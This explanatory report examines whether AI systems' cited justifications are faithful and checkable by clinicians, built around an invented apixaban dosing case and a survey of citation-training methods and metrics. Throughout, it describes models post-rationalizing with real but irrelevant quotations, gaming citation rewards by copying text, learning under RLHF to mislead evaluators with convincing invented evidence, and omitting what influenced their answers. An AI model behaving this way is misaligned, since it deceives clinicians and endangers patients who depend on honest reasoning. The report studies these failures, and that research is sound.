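# AI systems that justify their answers and cite evidence, and whether clinicians can check them

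## What it means to justify an answer with evidence

A justification, or rationale, is the text an AI system gives as its reasons for an answer. It may cite evidence, such as a clinical guideline or a drug label, or consist of argument alone. Developers train systems to produce justifications partly so that people can judge an answer before acting on it, but reading the justification is not always enough. An answer can be right even if the cited evidence does not support it, and convincing reasons may have played no part in producing the answer. The problem is worse for clinicians because their employers and the law often expect them to review what these systems produce, and they have little time to do it.

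### How a model comes to give reasons

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Developers train it on examples instead of writing in its knowledge by hand. They run huge numbers of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples gives the model a broad base of information, and further training shapes how it responds.

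Part of that further training uses examples. Developers give the model responses they want, such as answers to medical questions that quote a guideline, and the model learns to produce similar text. The other part, reinforcement learning, uses rewards. The model writes its own responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from an automatic check of the final answer, which suits mathematics and code, or from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score responses. Both kinds of training act on what the model writes, so a model can learn to produce a well-formed reason followed by a citation, whether or not that reason influenced the answer.

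Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without one on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then wrote a fluent, line-by-line justification, which included how a white cube counts as dark once it is in coffee. The model with one considered pencils, coffee beans and candles before answering "coffee bean".

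Citations usually depend on retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to the model to answer from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a typical setup in which a search program picked five short passages for each question. The prompt told the model to answer only from those passages and to cite one of them by number at the end of every sentence. This setup does not guarantee that the model used the passage it cites. The model may write an answer it already had from training and then attach whichever passage looks close enough, which Khan and Bhuyan call post-rationalization.

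### A constructed case

The following case is invented, but its dosing rule is real. Apixaban (brand name Eliquis) is an anticoagulant that doctors prescribe to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to lower their risk of stroke. Too low a dose probably leaves the patient at risk of clots, and too high a dose at risk of bleeding. For atrial fibrillation without certain heart-valve problems, the US label, which is the text the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves for prescribers, gives 5 mg twice daily as the dose for most patients. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised in April 2025, reserves 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics. One of them is a high level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys clear it poorly.

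| Criterion on the label | The patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 78 | No |
| Weight 60 kg or under | 58 kg | Yes |
| Serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or over | 1.4 mg/dL | No |

A patient meets one of a drug label's three criteria for a reduced dose, so the label dose is still 5 mg. A hospital doctor asks about the case, using an AI system that has the referral letter and has retrieved the label. The system advises 2.5 mg twice daily. It accurately quotes the label's passage on the reduced dose, including all three criteria, and adds that the patient is elderly and light, with borderline kidney function.

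The quotation is genuine, but the advice does not follow from it. The output also omits the remark that changed the answer. Near the end of the referral letter, the family doctor writes that the patient bruises easily and would probably do better on the low dose. With only that remark removed, the same system recommends 5 mg.

A deletion of this kind is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input and compares the resulting change in the answer with the justification. Researchers often add a detail instead, called a cue, and check whether it changes the answer and whether the justification mentions that effect. The cues in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) include a colleague's opinion and a local practice.

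Both halves of the case are plausible. Human prescribers make the same dosing error, so the system's advice looks much like something a colleague might have written. *Guideline-discordant dosing of direct-acting oral anticoagulants in the veterans health administration* (Rose, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined US veterans' records from 2010 to 2016 and found 242 patients on apixaban whose only criterion for a reduced dose was low weight. Of these, 28 (12%) received the reduced dose. Among the 8,611 patients whose only criterion was age, 1,773 (21%) did, and a creatinine just under the cutoff raised the odds of a reduced dose about fivefold compared with a creatinine below 1. Rose and colleagues suggest that some prescribers found the rule taxing to apply, or thought one criterion was enough.

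The closest real evidence on the remark comes from Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of eight models, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while the rates for the Gemini 3 Pro configurations barely changed. The experiment tested diagnoses and next steps rather than doses, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, so its numbers do not apply to the apixaban case. Lopez and colleagues also warn that a clinician's suggestion can reappear in the output as though the model had reached it independently,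 and that warning does apply.

The same study suggests that such influence is not always a fault. Expert reasoning improved the results of all 21 configurations, by 20.4 points on average, although some of that gain came from simply echoing the experts. A referral letter contains information about the patient, and a good system should take it into account. In this case, the system gave the hospital doctor only a quotation from the label. If it had written that it was departing from the label because the family doctor was worried about bleeding, the hospital doctor could have weighed that worry.

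### Four questions about one prescription

Whether the answer is right depends on the standard, which here is the label, and a different standard might give a different verdict. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion*, followed 1,944 Korean patients who, like the invented one, met exactly one criterion for reducing the dose. Their doctors had put 51% of them on the reduced dose. After a year, there was no significant difference between the two doses in strokes and other clots or in major bleeding. But there were only 15 events of each kind, and the result for clots is compatible with anything from roughly a quarter of the risk to one and a half times the risk on the lower dose. This is too little evidence to overturn the label, but it does mean that "wrong by the label" and "bad for the patient" are separate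 findings, and anyone who scores a system's answers has to choose between them.

Evidence supports a claim when it establishes the whole claim on its own. In the apixaban case, the claim is that this patient should take 2.5 mg, but the quoted rule, applied to the patient's own figures, shows that the patient should not. A program that checked only whether the quoted words appear in the label would pass the citation. An accurate quotation can also mislead if it concerns different patients. The label also contains the sentence "The recommended dose of ELIQUIS is 2.5 mg taken orally twice daily", but that sentence applies to patients who have just had a hip or knee replaced.

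A justification can also misrepresent what produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The system's paragraph about the label is plausible but unfaithful, because the remark changed the answer and the paragraph does not mention it. We can stipulate this only because the case is invented. Nobody can directly observe how a real model reaches a decision, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model.

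The last question is whether the reader can check the answer in time. Checking here means that a person tests an answer, its evidence or its reasoning before relying on it. With the quoted rule and the patient's three figures on one screen, checking the dose takes a few seconds. It takes much longer if the citation leads to the full label, whose numbered sections run to 17, and the weight is in a scanned letter. Zhang (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, complains that current systems' citations often point to broad texts that clinicians short of time cannot verify efficiently. The remark's influence is even harder to detect, because nothing on the screen reveals it and a doctor in a busy clinic will not rerun the question with parts of the letter removed. A reader may therefore quickly see that a dose is wrong but have no practical way to find out why the system chose it.

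A small change to the case can reverse the answer to one of these questions without affecting the answer to another. The last column of the table shows whether the doctor can tell in time if the dose is right.

| Version of the case | Right by the label? | Evidence supports it? | Stated reasons produced it? | Reader can tell in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with the rule and the figures side by side | No | No | No | Yes |
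| The patient is 82; the remark still decides the answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The patient also takes ketoconazole, which the output never mentions; the model misapplies the three-criteria rule and cites it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The system follows and cites a local dosing card that misprints "two" as "one" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The patient is 82 and the model applies the rule, but the citation is a link to the whole label and the weight is hard to find | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

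In the ketoconazole version, checking the citation can lead a careful doctor to the wrong dose. Ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, raises the level of apixaban in the blood, and a separate section of the label halves the 5 mg dose for patients who take both. The reduced dose is therefore right, but for a reason the system did not give. A doctor who tests the quoted rule will correctly see that it does not fit, and may well "correct" the prescription to 5 mg. With the misprinted card, a doctor who follows the citation finds full support for a mistake, which only someone who knows the label or opens it will notice.

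The dose for the 82-year-old patient is right and the label supports it, so for this prescription it hardly matters how the model reached its answer. But the defect in the citation puts other patients at risk. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) describes citations with this defect as "right for the wrong reason". A doctor who sees ten such answers, each citing the proper rule, will reasonably conclude that the system applies the rule. It doesn't, so it may recommend the wrong dose for a 78-year-old whose letter contains a similar remark. Faithfulness therefore matters most to readers who want to use the answers they have checked to decide whether to trust those they won't have time to check.

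### Why medicine, and who does the checking

Medicine suits these questions because a drug label or guideline often settles what the recommended answer was, which is rarely possible for advice about a business plan. Current systems also still fail in medicine in ways that matter. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury who were on continuous kidney replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis. The answers varied widely and often disagreed with the published evidence, yet the chatbots presented them confidently and sometimes with invented citations. This was a case series that tested free products on a difficult dosing problem, so it cannot give an error rate for medical AI in general.

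A wrong dose may also go unnoticed for a long time. *Prevalence of Potentially Inappropriate Apixaban Prescribing Within a Single‐Centre Tertiary Hospital* notes that one advantage of apixaban and related drugs over warfarin, the older anticoagulant, is that patients need no routine monitoring of the drug's effect. No routine blood test would therefore reveal that the patient in the constructed case was taking half the label dose, so the best chance to catch the error is when someone signs the prescription.

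The person checking the evidence is a clinician. Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. The professional still makes the decision and tends to be responsible for it. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on legal liability, gives its own example of an AI that supports a wrong dose of apixaban with a fabricated citation. Under current legal doctrine, as the article describes it, the physician bears the primary malpractice liability for failing to check that citation against the literature. The article calls this view incomplete because it ignores how the AI's fluent text made the false evidence look credible.

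The error in the constructed case is harder for a clinician to catch than a fabricated citation, because looking up the quotation only confirms that it is real. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other information shows that it is wrong, adds to the difficulty. Here the other information is three numbers in the chart. The referral letter adds to it too, because the hospital doctor reads that the family doctor favours the low dose, then sees the system recommend the low dose based on the label, and takes this for two opinions in agreement when there was only the family doctor's.

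## How models are trained to give reasons and cite sources

The hypothetical apixaban system gave an answer that looked like a sound justification, with a recommendation, an accurate quotation and a citation. Developers can train a model to write answers in this form in several ways, which differ in the data they need and in what they reward. The reward matters most because a model gets better at whatever is rewarded, which may be a lower standard than readers assume.

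### From human explanations to web citations

Early work trained models to imitate human explanations. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. People had marked whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and had written a short explanation of each label. A model trained on this data learns to produce both a label and an explanation, but training only makes the human wording more probable. The data is expensive because someone has to write every explanation. More data would not fix the deeper problem that the annotators gave their own reasons before the model had answered anything. A model that imitates them perfectly has learned how people justify such labels, but not how to report what influenced its own answer.

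OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of the language model GPT-3, could query a search engine several times, collect quotes and link the claims in its answer to them. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues explain in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) that its training combined human demonstrations with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Their own system, GopherCite, is the main example here because many later methods keep its general plan and replace one of its steps.

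### GopherCite, step by step

A team at the AI company DeepMind started from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). For each question, software fetched pages from Google Search, and the model wrote a short answer, the title of one of the pages and a quotation from that page. While the model wrote the quotation, the software could restrict it to text from the page so that it could not invent a quote.

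To get training examples, the team showed Gopher a few answers in the desired format and had it write tens of thousands more. Paid raters then compared two answers to the same question, each with its quotation. They marked whether each answer was "plausible", meaning only that it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the answer they preferred. The training data came only from raters whose preferences matched the researchers' own on at least 85% of a set of test items.

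Supervised training used about 5,000 examples that raters had marked as both plausible and supported, and took just 60 updates. Afterwards, the model copied its quotations exactly about three-quarters of the time, even without the restriction.

The reward model was a smaller language model with 7 billion parameters. It was trained on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether raters would call an answer plausible and supported. Its input included the chosen quotation but not the rest of the page, because the team wanted it to have the same information as a human reader. It therefore could not detect when text elsewhere on the page contradicted the quotation.

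The team then trained GopherCite with reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, adding a penalty that kept it from drifting too far from the supervised model and collapsing into a single high-scoring answer. They then sent new outputs to the raters to start the loop again. They went through this loop four times for short factual questions and twice more for questions that need an explanation.

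When answering a question, GopherCite could also write many candidate answers and return the one with the highest reward. The table shows how often raters judged its answers both plausible and supported, on 115 factual questions people had typed into Google and 121 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations.

| Version | Factual questions | Explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|
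| Supervised training, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several (64 factual, 16 explanatory) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human reference answers with evidence | 83.5% | none available |

The margins of error are about six to eight points, so the best version was close to the human answers on factual questions. In a direct comparison, raters preferred its factual answers to the reference answers about half the time (49.5%), and its explanations to top-rated Reddit answers 42.9% of the time. Choosing among many candidates helped more than reinforcement learning did. The two methods did not combine well on factual questions. Menick and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning had made the candidates less varied.

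GopherCite also used the reward model to decide when to abstain, returning "I don't know" if an answer scored below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the system attempted 70% of the questions, raters approved more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations. Clinicians would probably welcome a tool that declines when it is unsure, but the score predicts whether raters will approve of an answer, and they can approve of a false one.

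On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format for such errors. If no page says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the system has nothing to quote in support of the true answer.

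The GopherCite paper describes other limits. The system treated whatever pages the search returned as reliable, and a quotation could be cherry-picked or present one side of a dispute as settled. GopherCite also gave a single quotation, with no argument connecting it to the answer. Some claims need several pieces of evidence and an explanation of how they support the claim together. The apixaban dose, for example, depends on the label's rule, three figures from the chart and a comparison of them.

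Menick and colleagues also say that their method makes no attempt to guarantee faithfulness. GopherCite wrote its answer first and its quotation second. In their notation, with *c* for the retrieved pages:

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

The model therefore chose a quotation after it had written its answer. The quoted passage may still have influenced the answer, because the pages were in the model's input from the start, but the training did not require this.

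### Quoting first, and quoting from memory

In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) present FRONT, a method that trains a model to copy out supporting passages first and then write an answer based on them. To build the training data, they replaced most of the human rating with software. They retrieved the five most relevant documents for each of a set of real search queries and had ChatGPT write an answer with citations. A program trained on human judgments of full, partial and no support then helped filter out weak answers, leaving nearly 8,000. Finally, ChatGPT extracted the passages that supported each statement.

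Huang and colleagues trained small Llama 2 models in two stages. The models first learned to reproduce the passages and then give the answer. Because their answers sometimes did not match their own quotes, the second stage used pairs of responses with the same quotes, one continuing with the good answer and the other with a weaker model's answer. Direct preference optimization, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, raised the probability of the good answer relative to the weak one.

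On explanatory questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's citation score was 41 out of 100 when it learned to answer without quoting first. This score, which combines how fully the citations support the answer with how many of them are relevant, rose to 46 after the first stage and 57 after both. The answers did not improve, covering 9.6% of the reference claims without the quoting step and 9.2% with the full method. Annotators checked a sample of quotes and found that 86% to 94%, depending on the dataset, came from the document named. The others were invented or had the wrong document number, which GopherCite's restriction on copying would have prevented.

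When a model writes the quotes before the answer, they can influence the answer, because each word a language model writes depends on the text before it. But other text can influence which quotes the model chooses. In the apixaban case, a model could copy out the reduced-dose rule because of the family doctor's remark, then present its answer as based on the rule.

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced Quote-Tuning, which uses no retrieved documents and instead trains models to repeat text they memorised from Wikipedia, so that software can quickly confirm the wording. An answer's score is the share of its overlapping 25-character sequences that occur in Wikipedia. For each question the model writes several answers, and software picks two of similar length with clearly different scores, so no human ratings are needed. Direct preference optimization then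 trains the model to favour the higher-scoring answer.

This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on factual questions from 34.9% to 54.5%. When asked who held the record for Most Valuable Player awards in American professional basketball, the original model answered LeBron James, while the tuned model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, using some of Wikipedia's wording. Although the training did not reward truth, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, probably because Wikipedia is fairly reliable.

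The score is crude. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish many short quotes from a few long ones, and they leave rewarding complete or useful quotes to later work. If the trusted collection were drug labels, the phrase "2.5 mg taken orally twice daily" would be long enough to count as a quotation, no matter which patient the answer was about.

### Automatic rewards for citations

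By 2025 developers were training research agents, models that search repeatedly and then write long answers with citations. Rating such answers by hand is slow, so a second language model often rates them instead. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) published the code, data and reward formulas for DR Tulu, an agent with 8 billion parameters. They first used supervised training on about 16,000 examples of searches and answers, many written by GPT-5, and then reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions.

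The main reward comes from rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer to a particular question should meet. For most questions, a language model writes the first criteria from search results. During training, it adds more by comparing several of the agent's answers. The judge scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

A separate citation reward works claim by claim. The judge gives each claim a support score *r* of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited snippets support it fully, partially or not at all. It also gives a relevance score *p* of 1 or 0. A claim without a citation gets *p* = 1, and *r* is 0 if the judge thinks it needed a citation and 1 if not. The score for the claim is 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0. The whole reward is then:

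0.6 × (average claim score) + 0.4 × (share of citations that point to a real retrieved snippet)

The next table applies this formula to the apixaban output, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Claim | Cited snippet | *r* | *p* | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label reduces the dose for patients who meet two of three criteria | The label's rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This patient should take 2.5 mg | The label's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |

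The average claim score is 0.5 and the citation is real, so the reward is 0.7 out of 1. If the judge mistakes the rule for partial support of the second claim, the reward rises to 0.9. The wrong dose might still lose points under the rubrics, but it barely lowers the citation reward.

Judges can also apply a loose standard. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines its citation scores with the same weights, 0.6 and 0.4. Its instructions let the judge call a statement fully supported if most of its information comes from the snippet and the two are almost identical. A judge could therefore mark a sentence as fully supported when it copies the apixaban rule from the label but changes "two" to "one".

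Models can exploit citation rewards. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation score, and their method can add criteria that penalise copying. Quote-Tuning rewards much the same behaviour, so developers do not agree on whether more quoting is better. The citation reward may also matter less than its detailed design suggests. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without it, the results were similar, and they credit the rubrics for the gains.

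Those gains extended to medicine. Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, from 38.1 to 52.8. Shao and colleagues also worked with medical experts on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. Systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts the experts sought, but DR Tulu was competitive on how often the cited text fully supported its claims. DR Tulu also cites snippets, while Shao and colleagues say commercial research systems typically give only links to web pages.

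Several rewards from 2026 target narrower problems. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses the shortcuts that search agents learn when only the final answer counts. It splits a question into single steps and rewards the agent for identifying the right intermediate facts, citing evidence for them and connecting them to the answer. *MCite-RL* (2026) trains a model to cite part of an image, and bases some of the reward on how closely the region it marks overlaps the correct one. A reward like this could help with scanned referral letters. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a published author cited for a given passage. The model has to choose among papers retrieved from a scholarly index, so it cannot cite one that does not exist. The reward is reliable only if the author cited the right paper.

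### What a reward for text can teach

There is a simple argument that none of these rewards can teach faithfulness. The score depends on what the model wrote, what it cited and sometimes what it looked up, and these can be the same even when the causes differ. In the case of the 82-year-old patient, for example, either the label's rule or the family doctor's remark could lead the model to the correct recommendation with the same citation. Both runs would get the same score, so the reward would not favour the one in which the stated reason produced the recommendation.

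The first premise holds for the methods above, though some of them reward more than the finished answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes outcome-level rewards, which score only the complete response, from step-level rewards, which score each step of the reasoning. Scoring a search or the choice of an image region constrains the process somewhat, because it affects what the model reads next. Scoring a written reasoning step gives less assurance, since the model can write a good step and then ignore it. On the second premise, the post-rationalization that Khan and Bhuyan describe is a real counterpart to the invented case.

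The conclusion is too strong, however. Over thousands of training questions, a model that applies the retrieved rule will be right more often than one that follows stray remarks. Rewarding correct answers therefore favours models that use the rule, and their stated reasons will more often be the real ones, although the reward does not guarantee faithfulness.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found signs of this by-product. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer D. When the cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1, whose training mainly rewarded correct final answers, described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Chua and Evans suggest that writing out the relevant considerations helps a model reach correct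 answers. R1 still often leaves out the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a higher rate of 74.8% for R1, using more explicit hints and a broad definition of acknowledgement, but about one in four influenced responses still did not mention the hint.

A second experiment by Chua and Evans suggests that reward models can discourage such admissions. They collected pairs of responses with the same final answer, where only one admitted the cue's influence. A reward based only on the final answer would score both the same. GPT-4o stood in for a reward model and rated how well each response followed instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the response without the admission higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. One possible reason is that a reward model has no evidence that the cue changed the answer, so it may treat a true admission as made up. People may also prefer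 a tidy argument to one that wavers.

This evidence is indirect because Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers use and did not train any model on GPT-4o's scores. Some of the cues came with an instruction not to be biased by them, which would justify a lower rating for a response that admitted bias. But the preference also appeared with the professor cue, which had no such instruction.

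DR Tulu's citation formula could also discourage a model from admitting what influenced its answer. Suppose the apixaban output added a third, true claim, that the model chose the low dose because the family doctor favoured it. This claim rests on the referral letter, which is not a retrieved snippet, so it has no citation. Whether or not the claim is true, the reward falls from 0.7 to 0.6 if the judge marks it as needing a citation and rises to 0.8 if not.

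A model rewarded for human approval can also learn to be convincing when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Their 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers then trained the model using a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments. Approval rose by 6 points, but the answers were barely more accurate. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. On programming problems, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

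The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. It also picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these fragments caused problems even for evaluators who looked them up.

These models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators were not specialists in the subject of the passages. The programming reward also only imitated human approval. It checked whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The result is still hard to dismiss, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

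Developers of reasoning models such as R1 have since relied heavily on rewarding answers that software can check. In medicine, they can do the same for a dose specified on a drug label. When advice has no reference answer, they still need people or other models to judge the text, and a judge with little time can approve a well-argued mistake, just as a busy clinician can.

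## Whether the cited evidence supports the claim

Most methods for training models to cite sources need a person or program to decide whether a source supports a claim. The raters and judging models described so far used different standards, and some accepted a claim if the source covered most of it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, and much later work builds on it.

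### The "according to" test

The test puts "according to" and the source in front of the claim and asks whether a reader would agree with the result. Suppose *s* is a sentence, *t* is the time at which someone reads it, and *P* is the set of passages that the system cites. The sentence is attributable to *P* if an ordinary reader, at whatever level of confidence the evaluator sets, would affirm:

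According to *P*, *s*

The sentence also has to make sense on its own once a rater has filled in its gaps from the context. "The lower dose is appropriate here" doesn't name the drug or the dose, so a rater first expands it into something like "This patient should take 2.5 mg of apixaban twice daily for atrial fibrillation". The time matters too, because "the latest guideline recommends 5 mg" can become false when a new guideline is published.

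Evidence can support a claim even if the reader has to do some reasoning to connect them. In one of the paper's examples, the evidence gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and the claim is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. Comparing a patient's age, weight and creatinine with the cutoffs on the apixaban label is a similar step. But Rashkin and colleagues list the film example among the difficult ones, because it takes arithmetic and some background knowledge, which readers have to different degrees. A cardiologist may judge that a passage supports a claim when a layperson would not. To limit such differences, Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to assume nothing beyond the text and to reject any output that changed even a slight detail or left out important context.

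By design, the test does not measure whether the source is right. GopherCite's answer that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" passes because the company's slogan supports it. Rashkin and colleagues leave truth and source quality to other measures.

### Real papers on the wrong subject

Confirming that a source exists is the easiest and weakest check, and early chatbots often failed it. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* describes a GPT-4 chat tool that often added unrequested references to its answers. The researchers looked for 162 of these references and confirmed that 60 (37%) existed.

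Newer models invent fewer references, but many of the real ones they cite are useless. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases that doctors easily confuse with each other. The models had no documents to consult, so they cited from memory. When not asked for identifiers from PubMed, the main US database of medical papers, they gave almost none. The researchers then told three of the models to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim.

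| Model | Identifiers cited | Paper exists | Paper is about neuromuscular disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 94.1% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 91.6% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 93.3% | 10.4% |

A clinician who looks up one of these identifiers will usually find a real paper. Ahmed and colleagues consider this worse than having no citation, because a quick lookup seems to confirm the claim. Even the last column overstates how often the citations support the claim, since it counts any paper on a neuromuscular disease. The figures apply to models that cite from memory on rare diseases, and systems that retrieve documents should do much better.

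Ahmed and colleagues built such a system from PubMed records and curated references, and all 203 papers it cited were in the right field. They also had GPT-4.1 compare 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the cited papers, and they report that 99% were supported. However, they counted a claim as supported whenever the abstract did not contradict it. The abstract established the claim in only 53% of cases, and in another 46% it covered the same topic without asserting the claim. Only 53% of the claims therefore pass the "according to" test, although the full papers may support some of the rest.

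Text on the right topic can also do little to settle a question. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, had models label health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed, and scored them from 0 to 1 with equal weight on each label. The average score was 0.33 when the models were given only the claim, 0.34 when they were also given abstracts retrieved from PubMed, and 0.65 when they were given the reference evidence that came with the claims. The models could evidently use good evidence, but the retrieved abstracts seldom provided it. Retrieval helped more with scientific claims than with public-health claims, for which a research abstract is often the wrong kind of source.

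### Scoring an answer by its citations

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turns the "according to" test into two scores that software can compute, using a program trained to decide whether one text implies another. The program's output, φ(passages, *s*), is 1 if it decides that the passages imply the statement *s*, and 0 otherwise.

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. If *C* is the set of passages cited for *s*, then:

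recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can support it without *c*:

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

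The table shows the scores for a short invented answer about the patient from the apixaban case. Source A is the label's dosing rule for atrial fibrillation, B is the label's sentence about patients who have just had a hip or knee replaced, and C is the patient's chart.

| Statement | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label's usual dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
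| This patient meets one of the three criteria for a reduced dose. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 1, B: 0, C: 1 |
| This patient should take 5 mg twice daily. | A | 0 | A: 0 |
| Apixaban lowers the risk of stroke. | none | 0 | none |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and citation precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The statement in the second row needs both the rule and the chart, so both citations count. The sentence about surgery adds no support. The third statement gives the right dose but isn't fully supported, because it cites only the rule, which contains nothing about this patient. Citing the chart as well would raise recall to 0.75 and precision to 0.83.

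Every statement in this answer is true, but half are not supported by their citations. An answer that faithfully copied a misprinted dosing card could score 1 on both measures despite being wrong. Gao and colleagues also found a difference between correctness and citation support in real output. When ChatGPT answered ambiguous factual questions from five retrieved passages, it included 40.4% of the correct short answers, with a citation recall of 73.6%. When it answered from memory and software attached the best-matching passage to each statement afterwards, it included 38.3% of the correct short answers, but citation recall fell to 26.7%.

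Both scores are all-or-nothing. A statement with four supported details and one unsupported detail gets the same 0 as one that is entirely made up, although a doctor would treat the two very differently. A citation that supports half of a statement also gets no credit for precision if another citation supports all of it. A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieves, so Gao and colleagues score correctness and fluency separately.

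### Web sources for medical questions

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar check for medical answers, called SourceCheckup. The figures below are from this first version, and a journal version followed in 2025. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions, based in equal parts on the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, the doctors' reference work UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five models answered the questions and listed web addresses as sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared each statement with every source listed for that answer. A statement passed if at least one source supported it.

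| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

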